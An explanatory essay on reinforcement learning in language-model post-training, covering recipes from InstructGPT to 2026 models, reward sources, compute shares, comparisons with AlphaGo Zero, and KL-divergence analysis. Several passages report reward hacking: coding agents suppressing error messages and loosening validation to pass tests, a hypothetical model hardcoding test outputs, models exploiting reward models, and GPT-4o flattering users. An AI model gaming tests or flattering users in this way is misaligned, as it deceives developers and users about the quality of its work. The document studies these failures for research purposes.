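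Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, from the same year, kept this structure but used a language model instead of people to judge harmlessness. Its reward model learned from about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and about 183,000 model-generated comparisons for harmlessness.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's annotators made more than a million comparisons. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained early versions of the chat model with rejection sampling alone, and added PPO on top for later versions. The PPO stage lasted 200 to 400 batches of 512, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 episodes, which is shorter than InstructGPT's.

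With Llama 3, Meta dropped the policy gradient. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons, typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, fine-tuned on the answers that the reward model scored highest, and finished with DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and produced models that followed instructions better.

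### The move to checkable answers

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 with SFT, then DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards. GPT-4o, rather than people, ranked the answers for most of the DPO pairs, which numbered about 270,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement-learning stage used only about 30,000 prompts, split between maths problems and instructions that a program could check.

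*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, reconstructs DeepSeek's reasoning behind R1 from the company's January 2025 report. DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning had relied on supervised data that took a long time to gather, so the team tried using none. They ran GRPO directly on the base model DeepSeek-V3, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the right format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was badly written. For R1, the team added a small set of curated examples at the start of training to fix the form of the output.

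R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, according to a later version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Each step used 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes, about twenty times as many as InstructGPT. R1's training had four stages: SFT on the curated examples, GRPO on reasoning problems, another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that added preference rewards.

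Olmo 3 (2025), also from the Allen Institute, has the same three stages as Tülu 3. The institute trained its reasoning models on DPO pairs that needed no judge, because a large model generated the preferred answer and a very small model generated the rejected one. It then trained them with a modified GRPO on roughly 100,000 prompts covering maths, code, instruction following and general chat. For the 3.1 release, the institute resumed the 32-billion-parameter run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 113,000 GPU-hours.

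### Specialists and distillation in 2026

Several of the Chinese developers who publish the most detail now train a set of specialists with reinforcement learning, then merge them into one model. Xiaomi described this approach in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and DeepSeek applies it to a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trains each specialist with SFT and then GRPO in an area such as mathematics, coding, agent work or instruction following. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different penalties on length. It then uses more than ten of these specialists as teachers for the final model.

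Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, seems to have moved the same way. The abstracts of *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) both describe joint reinforcement learning, which in K2.5 covers text and images together. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026). The best available summary is *Kimi K3*, a third party's notes on the technical report. The notes describe supervised fine-tuning, followed by nine specialist models divided by domain and reasoning effort, which are then merged by distillation.

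The merging method is on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then gives its own probability for each token in it. In *GLM-5* (2026), the developer Zhipu AI runs this through its reinforcement-learning code by swapping the advantage of each token for

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.10, the advantage is 0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.20 and −2.30 when the teacher gives it 0.01. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives one advantage to a whole answer. Zhipu needs only one answer per prompt at this stage, compared with 32 in its GRPO runs. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary because it found estimates from the sampled token alone noisy and often unstable.

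Distillation makes it harder to say how strongly reinforcement learning shapes a released model. In DeepSeek-V4, it entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used in its predecessor, V3.2. At that stage, the final model is trained to match teachers that were trained with reinforcement learning, and does not optimise a reward itself. This may lose little of the teachers' performance. On maths and coding benchmarks, Xiaomi's distilled model equalled or beat its strongest teacher in most domains.

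Zhipu uses distillation mainly to restore skills eroded by training on one goal after another. GLM-5 goes through SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, reinforcement learning on agent tasks, a general stage for chat, and then distillation from its own earlier checkpoints. The reasoning stage uses right-or-wrong rewards. To avoid problems that are too easy to give a gradient, Zhipu favours those that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could. It also removed the KL penalty from this stage to speed up improvement. The agent stage uses more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, plus terminal and search tasks.

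Reinforcement learning is central again in Xiaomi's newest release, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Xiaomi trained the model in one large mixed GRPO run, then used distillation to broaden its abilities. Each step takes 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 25,088 episodes. An episode is usually an agent's whole run, and episodes average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so one step processes at least 2.7 billion tokens. By comparison, all of InstructGPT's episodes totalled at most about half a billion tokens, including prompts.

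The task mix is 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% context following. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, the larger model, Pro, improved from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run, and the smaller, Flash, from 48.7 to 65.7. Xiaomi discards groups of attempts that all passed or all failed. Its published objective constrains each update much less than InstructGPT's did. It has no KL term and initially lets token ratios range from 0.2 to 5.0, whereas PPO usually clips them at 0.8 and 1.2.

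| Model | Training after SFT | Source of reward | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO | Reward model from human rankings | 31,000 prompts, 256,000 episodes |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | Human comparisons for helpfulness, AI comparisons for harmlessness | About 318,000 comparisons |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Two reward models from human comparisons | 100,000–200,000 PPO episodes |
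| Llama 3 (2024) | Rejection sampling and DPO | Human comparisons | Six rounds |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO, then PPO | Mostly AI comparisons, then checkers | About 30,000 prompts for PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO, SFT, more GRPO | Checkers, with preference reward models at the end | 5.3 million episodes for R1-Zero |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DPO, then modified GRPO | Pairs from a strong and a weak model, then checkers and an AI judge | About 100,000 prompts for GRPO |
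| GLM-5 (2026) | Reasoning, agent and general reinforcement learning, then distillation | Checkers, reward models and AI judges | Over 10,000 software environments |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | GRPO on specialists, then distillation | Checkers and an AI judge with rubrics | More than ten specialists |
| MiMo-V2.6 (2026) | One mixed GRPO run, then distillation | Tests, similarity metrics and AI graders | 25,088 episodes per step |

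The algorithm changed less over these four years than the reward did. Nearly every recipe with a policy gradient uses PPO or a close descendant, but less of the reward now comes directly from people.

### What closed developers leave out

The companies with the most widely used chatbots publish much less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) states that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) gives slightly more detail, stating that Google had increased the compute for reinforcement learning, with a focus on verifiable rewards and on rewards from models that write out their judgements.

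None of the three documents names the policy-gradient algorithm or gives the number of episodes, the size of any KL penalty, the number of human comparisons, the share of compute, or the weights on the different rewards. OpenAI's May 2025 account of ChatGPT updates lists several kinds of reward, including whether users like the answer, but omits their weights, even though the weights were part of the problem with the GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

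Claims about "current methods" therefore rest largely on a few open recipes, most from Chinese developers. Closed developers may run something similar. A wholly different technique is unlikely because researchers move between companies and the published methods work, but a closed developer could easily train for ten times as long without outsiders knowing.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

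Developers have published only a few figures that allow a comparison with pretraining, and these don't all measure the same thing. The earliest is InstructGPT's 1.6%. For R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues give 147,000 GPU-hours, which covers R1-Zero, R1 and the generation of training examples. DeepSeek had used about 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain V3, so that total is between 5% and 6% of the pretraining figure. In its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), the company put its post-training budget, which includes stages other than reinforcement learning, at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

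Some developers of closed models have indicated that they are scaling up reinforcement learning, but have not disclosed its share of training compute. OpenAI said, in a passage about scaling reinforcement learning, that o3 (April 2025) used about ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1. xAI claimed to have trained Grok 4 (July 2025) with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If xAI meant this literally, the share was far higher than any in the open reports, but xAI gave no figures to support the claim.

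Outside estimates cover some of what developers have not disclosed, but with large errors. In January 2025, Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1 had cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the full 147,000 GPU-hours at $294,000.

MiMo-V2.6 allows a rough estimate of how much reinforcement learning added to the cost of pretraining in 2026. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. DeepSeek spent about $5.3 million pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters (those used to process each token). If cost scales with tokens and active parameters, pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 30 trillion tokens, with 42 billion active parameters, would have cost about $12 million. Reinforcement learning would then have added about a fifth to the pretraining cost for Pro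 and, by the same calculation, 13% for Flash. Xiaomi's hardware and prices surely differ from DeepSeek's, so either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The share is much smaller when measured in tokens. *MiMo-V2.6* charts 30 training steps. If that was the whole run, Pro processed about 80 to 110 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, roughly 0.3% of its pretraining tokens, over about 750,000 episodes. That is only three times as many episodes as InstructGPT and far fewer than R1-Zero. The money went on long episodes and on scoring them. For Pro, sampling the attempts took 43.8% of the cost, grading them 12.7%, and updating the model 43.5%.

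The share of spending has clearly risen since 2022, probably about tenfold in the open recipes, but it is a poor measure of optimisation pressure. More than half of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's budget went to evaluating the model's attempts rather than updating the model.

### Where human preference still enters

Developers can test automatically whether code works, but many users also care whether it is maintainable, and no automated check determines whether a web page looks good or a reply sounds kind. Developers handle these qualities in different ways, few of which still involve a person comparing two answers.

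DeepSeek-R1 used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last reinforcement-learning stage. These rewards came from reward models for general helpfulness and safety. Guo, Yang and colleagues kept this part short because longer training on those rewards led the model to exploit them. DeepSeek-V3 chose the preferred answers for the helpfulness reward model, so people influenced that reward only indirectly.

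In its general stage, Zhipu combines rule-based rewards, conventional reward models and language models that write evaluations. The reward models give steady scores, but the policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. The language models are harder to exploit this way, but their scores are noisier. Zhipu also uses expert answers written by people as anchors for style, because it found that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic and recognisably machine-written answers.

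DeepSeek-V4 was trained without a conventional reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* treats RLHF as the older method, which needs extensive human annotation. For tasks without a checker, the model being trained judges answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek needed only a small, varied set of human annotations for this and describes the scoring as highly robust. This approach calls for caution, because a model that grades its own work may miss mistakes for the same reasons it made them.

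Xiaomi adds judgements of quality to its test results. For some coding tasks, it multiplies the test result (0 or 1) by a score for the solution and a score for how the agent worked. A solution that passes with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.4, and one that fails gets 0 regardless of those scores. For the other coding tasks, a grader model compares all the attempts at a task and shifts credit towards the better ones. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so each pass has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure has −0.5. If the grader rates one pass half as good as the other, the passes' advantages become 0.67 and 0.33, and the failures' stay the same.

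In a test on Flash with coding tasks only, training without this grader made the agent's runs lengthen rapidly, and the gains in pass rate were hard to sustain. The models also picked up habits such as suppressing error messages and loosening validation, which helped them pass tests but made the code worse. With the grader, pass rates kept rising through step 52, and patches tended to be smaller and easier to maintain.

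For open-ended visual design, Xiaomi's grader compares finished pages side by side and rewards the clearly better ones. InstructGPT's contractors did nearly the same with text, but now a model makes the individual comparisons, while people mostly choose the tasks, write or approve the criteria, and supply a few examples.

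## What it means to call these methods weak, and the comparison with AlphaGo

People who call PPO and its relatives weak optimisers may mean any of four things:

- Training moves the model only a little, as measured by the KL divergence from the reference model.
- The rewards carry little information. A right-or-wrong check on a 10,000-token solution yields at most one bit, while next-token training learns something from every token.
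- The algorithm lacks components that strong learning systems have, such as look-ahead search.
- Training cannot reach behaviour that the base model never shows, because it can only reward answers that the model happens to sample.

A method can be weak in one of these senses and strong in another. Suppose a coding model cheats in one in 1,000 of its answers to a task, by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs. The checker accepts the cheat, and training raises its frequency to 99%. Training has added no new behaviour, so the example is no evidence that the method is strong in the last sense. But training has moved the policy 6.8 nats on that prompt, about ten times as far as the toy policy moved when it went from naming Ramaphosa half the time to always naming him.

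AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned Go by playing against itself, without human examples. Its only reward was for winning or losing a game of about 200 moves, which is as sparse as any reward for a chatbot. But it had a powerful search and went from random moves to superhuman play.

### "Just barely RL" or "a very strong optimizer"

The best-known version of the claim is *RLHF is just barely RL*, which Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, posted in August 2024. "RL is powerful. RLHF is not," he writes. He compares RLHF with the original AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players. AlphaGo trained on the actual goal, winning the game. Karpathy imagines that DeepMind had used human feedback instead. Labellers would pick the board position they liked better from each pair. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate these "vibe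 checks", and the program would learn moves that led to high-scoring positions.

He gives two reasons why this would fail. The first is that people's impressions of a position are only a proxy for winning and can be wrong. The second, which he considers much worse, is that training would soon turn up positions unlike any in the reward model's data that scored highly by accident. He thinks language models have both problems. A chatbot trained for too long may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score that highly. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but further training turns up others, so they have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

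Karpathy still considers RLHF useful. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick a good one out of several, so labellers can give better guidance by comparing outputs than by writing demonstrations. A strong enough reward model can also penalise invented facts. But he doesn't think RLHF is the kind of reinforcement learning that produced AlphaGo.

Karpathy's argument is almost entirely about the reward rather than the algorithm. His second reason requires a fairly capable optimiser, since a weak one would never find the nonsense answers. Lambert describes the same failure in his textbook and calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts every possible increase in reward from its environment. He considers over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. The two men mostly agree on the facts. Developers have to stop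 RLHF early to limit over-optimisation, which Karpathy treats as a weakness of the method and Lambert as a sign of the optimiser's strength.

Lambert's statement goes too far if taken literally. In the NarrativeQA experiment by Razin and colleagues, PPO alone got stuck at less than a fifth of the reward it reached when run after supervised fine-tuning. An optimiser can be very good at exploiting the outputs a model already samples and still miss most of the available reward.

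Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown production-grade reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, because objective rewards are hard to define there. This was a fair description in August 2024, but it soon became outdated. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the following month, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards, followed in January 2025. R1-Zero solves 77.9% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), while GPT-4o solves 9.3%.

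Karpathy's own examples test his claim better than competition maths, which is hardly an open domain. Two of them involved software: rewriting Java code in Python and answering a question about a failed installation. Zhipu and Xiaomi now train on large numbers of software tasks with automatic tests, and GLM-5's training includes terminal tasks fairly similar to the installation question. His other two examples were summarising an article and telling a joke. Rewards for those still come mostly from models that imitate or replace a human judge. DeepSeek, which used such rewards only in a short final phase of R1's training, calls scaling up reinforcement learning without a reliable reward an open challenge. Karpathy's claim is therefore out of date for work that a program can check, but still largely true for other work.

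Karpathy still distrusts reward functions, which he calls "super sus", and wants different ways of learning, though he expects reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to keep growing (The Decoder, *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*).

### How AlphaGo Zero improves

The AlphaGo comparison also supports an argument about the algorithms themselves, which Karpathy does not make. Even with a perfect reward, PPO and GRPO would lack most of the components of AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero.

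AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs two things, as *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, explains. One is a probability for each move. The other is a value, an estimate of how well the game will turn out from there. Monte Carlo tree search then uses both to look ahead. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not examined, gets the network's value for it, and updates the average value of every move along the way. At each position, the simulation follows the move a with the highest

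$$Q(a) + c \, p(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, p(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network gives a high probability or that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, and c is 1. The search has tried A 20 times, with an average value of 0.45, and B four times, with an average of 0.60. Counting the visit that first opened the position, N is 25. A scores 0.45 + 0.6 × 5/21, or 0.59, and B scores 0.60 + 0.1 × 5/5, or 0.70, so the next simulation tries B. If those averages hold, after 100 simulations in total B will have about 60 visits and A about 35.

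The program chooses its move from these visit counts and then trains the network to reproduce them. In this position, the target for B is 60%, up from 10%. The program also trains the value output to predict who won the game. The next search starts with better probabilities and values, so it finds better moves, and those become the next targets.

GRPO would instead play whole games from the position and make every move in the won games a little more likely, including the mistakes. It has no search, value network, store of old games or bonus for rarely tried moves. Of these four, PPO has only the value network. Researchers have tried adding each of the four to language models, with mixed results.

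### Look-ahead search

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, ran this kind of search on models already trained with PPO. Developers usually discard PPO's value network after training, but their method, PPO-MCTS, uses it to guide the choice of each token, with 50 simulations per token.

In one task, the model had to continue a negative opening in a positive tone. PPO alone succeeded 52% of the time, and PPO with tree search (PPO-MCTS) succeeded 87% of the time. Human judges found PPO-MCTS's continuations closer to the desired tone in 49% of comparisons and PPO's in 27%. Running PPO for four times as many steps did not close the gap. PPO had therefore missed a lot of the available reward, on a task where the model already succeeded often.

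Drawing 50 complete answers and keeping the one the value network ranked highest did not help either, as the result was no better than one random answer. Ranking the answers by the reward itself would have provided a stronger baseline for the search.

The benefit nearly disappeared on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the task closest to real chatbot use. The average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate with human judges rose by 5 percentage points. By a naive estimate, 50 simulations per token make generation 100 times slower, though reusing parts of the search tree reduces the slowdown.

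All this happened at answer time, without changing the model. AlphaGo Zero trains on its search results, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues name two obstacles to doing the same with a language model. Building the tree takes more compute than sampling answers, and the visit counts may mean little with so many possible tokens. A Go board has 361 points, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. If 50 simulations are spread over 50 candidates, each candidate gets about one visit.

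DeepSeek tried the full loop while developing R1. It prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps, searched over those steps using a pretrained value model, trained both the policy and the value model on the answers it found, and repeated the process. The space of possible texts grew exponentially, and when DeepSeek capped the number of extensions at each point, the search got stuck in local optima. The larger problem was that the value model, which guided the search at every step, was hard to train well. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that search can improve answers during inference, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains a significant challenge. It adds that this doesn't mean the approach can't work.

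Later work addresses parts of the problem. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training with verifiable rewards. It searches over chunks of 256 tokens, so a 16,384-token solution is at most 64 chunks deep. Longer chunks made the search less likely to find a correct path. Its training run of 100 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, is too short to show whether the loop keeps producing gains. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tested AlphaZero-style search on grade-school maths problems and a number puzzle called Game24, and found that accuracy fell once the number of simulations passed a moderate level. Errors in the value estimates could explain this, because a longer search has more chances to find a bad step with a high estimate. The paper proposes a modified search to fix the problem, but again for answering questions and not for training.

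According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), search on language models has two main uses, improving answers directly and generating solutions for later fine-tuning. The second is closer to AlphaGo Zero, and researchers were still working on it in September 2026, in papers such as *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). But DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi describe no tree search in their 2026 training recipes. They do use on-policy distillation, which resembles the other half of AlphaGo Zero, training a model to match stronger probabilities. Those probabilities come from specialist teacher models instead of a search, so the student stops improving this way once it has caught up with its teachers.

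Search may also have returned in another form. Within one long answer, R1 tries an approach, detects an error and goes back. It uses fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Nobody programmed this search, and GRPO reinforced it only because it led to correct answers. A majority vote over many answers still raises R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, so outside help remains useful. Even so, the complaint that these systems have no search is less convincing for a reasoning model than for InstructGPT.

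### Reliable value estimates

PPO does have a value network. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this network estimates expected reward accurately, using two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on school and competition maths.

To find the true value of a partial solution, the researchers had the model finish it 256 times and counted the successes. This is easy with text, because a program can return to any point by feeding the unfinished solution back in. The value network predicted these values poorly for the larger model on competition problems. Few predictions fell within 0.05 of the true value at the start of training, and the share rose only gradually to 65%. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors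 also grew towards the end of a solution. The usual diagnostic, which measures how much of the variation in rewards the network explains, had given good results despite these errors.

The team's alternative, VinePPO, replaces PPO's value network with estimates from sampling and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. After every reasoning step, the model completes the solution nine times. If two of nine completions succeed before a step and six of nine succeed after it, that step's tokens get an advantage of 4/9, or 0.44.

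VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets with both models, and its lead was larger on the harder problems. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and up to twice as long with the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the large one, even though the team had tuned the settings for PPO.

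This is the best direct evidence that current methods are weak in the third sense, because one component barely worked and a working version helped. But the evidence comes from fairly short solutions. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens, and completing the answer nine times after every step would take an enormous amount of compute.

DeepSeek had related trouble with value networks. On a maths benchmark, PPO with the common setting of λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO. It came close only at λ = 1, where the value network serves purely as a baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that long reasoning makes value prediction harder still, because the model may later retract what it has written.

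DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score whether each step is correct, and gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, automatic labels for the steps were unreliable, and human labels don't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining that model complicates the training process. Process reward models were still useful for ranking finished answers, but their benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

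### Reuse of old data

Programs that learn Atari games often keep a large store of past moves, called a replay buffer, and train on each one many times. AlphaGo Zero also trains on games played by earlier versions of itself, because the search result for a position is still useful for training after the network has changed.

Old answers are less useful to a policy gradient because an answer's advantage measures how much better or worse it was than what the model usually wrote at the time, and the model may now write differently. Even the small mismatch between sampler and trainer can make training collapse. A large replay buffer would be much riskier, so developers usually discard each batch after one or a few steps.

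Old answers do work well as examples to imitate. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 samples from R1's development, and it reached 72.6% on AIME. The same kind of base model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Most of that difference probably comes from having a much stronger teacher, so the comparison doesn't test how well a model learns from its own old answers. But it does show how much a model can learn from stored answers that a policy gradient would discard.

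### Directed exploration

AlphaGo Zero's search gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. A language model in training only samples from its own probabilities, so an approach with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never come up.

Evolution strategies explore differently, by changing the model's parameters instead of sampling its tokens. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a model at each step and added small random noise ε to all the parameters of each copy. Every copy then answered the problems, always choosing its most probable token. The team rescaled the 30 rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a score Z for each copy, and moved the original model towards the noise that had worked:

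$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{30} \sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
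| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies won in all seven cases with a single set of hyperparameters, while the team tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. In the first row, the starting model's success rate was 0.1%. At that rate, only about 3% of groups of 30 answers contain a correct one, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from, yet evolution strategies made real progress from the same model. However, the comparison covers only one puzzle and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Evolution strategies also search with random noise, which is not directed exploration in AlphaGo Zero's sense.

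Qiu and colleagues also report less reward hacking with evolution strategies. When they rewarded models only for short answers, reinforcement learning without a penalty for drift tended to produce short, useless answers, while evolution strategies mostly did not. Commenters on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the paper, doubt that this will generalise. One points out that both methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward, so they should end up exploiting the same errors in the reward. The commenter later allows that large noise smooths the objective and may favour solutions that survive small changes to the parameters, but sees no reason why honest solutions should survive them better. That objection seems right, and a test on one reward cannot settle it.

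### Whether a good starting model makes the extra parts unnecessary

The usual reply is that simple methods outperform more complex ones because pretraining has already made good answers fairly likely, so a crude update is enough to make them more common. Ahmadian and colleagues explain PPO's poor results this way. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, began with random play and needed search to find good moves at all. It also helps language models that a reward, however little information it carries, concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve.

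DeepSeek's results support this. Its early runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on AIME, but runs with 32 billion parameters or more did. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter model with specialised maths pretraining later reached 22.3% after roughly 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own chat version. The evolution result also supports this. Each update combines only 30 random directions out of billions, which probably works only because improvements lie close to the starting model in a great many directions.

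However, better components may still help when the starting model is good. Kazemnejad and colleagues accept the same premise but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that computation is best used to gather more experience when a policy starts out random, but that it makes sense to devote more of it to getting each update right when the policy is already capable. Their results support this for maths with a reliable checker. Ahmadian and colleagues worked with short answers and a learned reward, where precise credit for each step probably matters less.

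The failures with search are not conclusive either. DeepSeek's attempt failed largely because of its value model, so it shows that search with bad value estimates isn't worthwhile. VinePPO shows that good estimates are possible with extra computation, but no one appears to have combined such estimates with a long run of search and retraining on a large model.

A decisive experiment would give GRPO and a search-based method the same base model, the same hard-to-fool checker and the same total computation, including every simulation and extra completion, and run both until they stopped improving. The problems should range from those the base model often solves to those it fails in thousands of attempts. If simple methods succeed because they start from a good base model, the two should perform about equally on the easier problems, and search should pull ahead as the base model's success rate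 approaches zero. If search also fails on the hardest problems, even with accurate values, then the parts of AlphaGo that simple methods lack matter less for language than the comparison suggests. We would learn little about this from running the test with a learned reward, because a stronger search would also find the reward model's mistakes sooner.

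## How far training moves the model: KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

If RLHF is barely reinforcement learning, it should leave the model close to where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence from the reference model. For training with a KL penalty, the optimal model has an exact formula, so we can calculate how far a perfect optimiser would move the model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

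As in the South African example, the best policy reweights each answer by e to the power r/β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that nothing does better, solve for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and substitute the result into the training objective. The reference model cancels:

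$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the one best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole run.

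Suppose the reference model can give three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, and dividing these by their sum, 1.69, gives the second row below.

| Policy | Reward-0 answer | Reward-1 answer | Reward-3 answer | Average reward | KL (nats) |
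|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.2 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.6 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares every multiplier, so the rare answer's goes from 20 to 403.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this is Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e to the power r/β is the likelihood of the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the best policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Setting β to 0.5 squares the likelihood, which is like counting the same evidence twice.

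On this reading, a perfect optimiser only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. The reading also distinguishes a reward that describes the wrong target from training that fails to reach the target. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among the answers tied for first place. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

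### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A figure like 2.2 nats means little by itself. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, gives it a scale. The kept answers follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones, and the divergence between the two is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer's rank u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of n answers has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. Ties make the true divergence smaller, so the formula is only an upper bound.

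The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. Except when n is small, each extra nat takes nearly three times as many samples. So if training moves a model by 6 nats, the model has changed about as much as if it always gave the best of 1,000 attempts.

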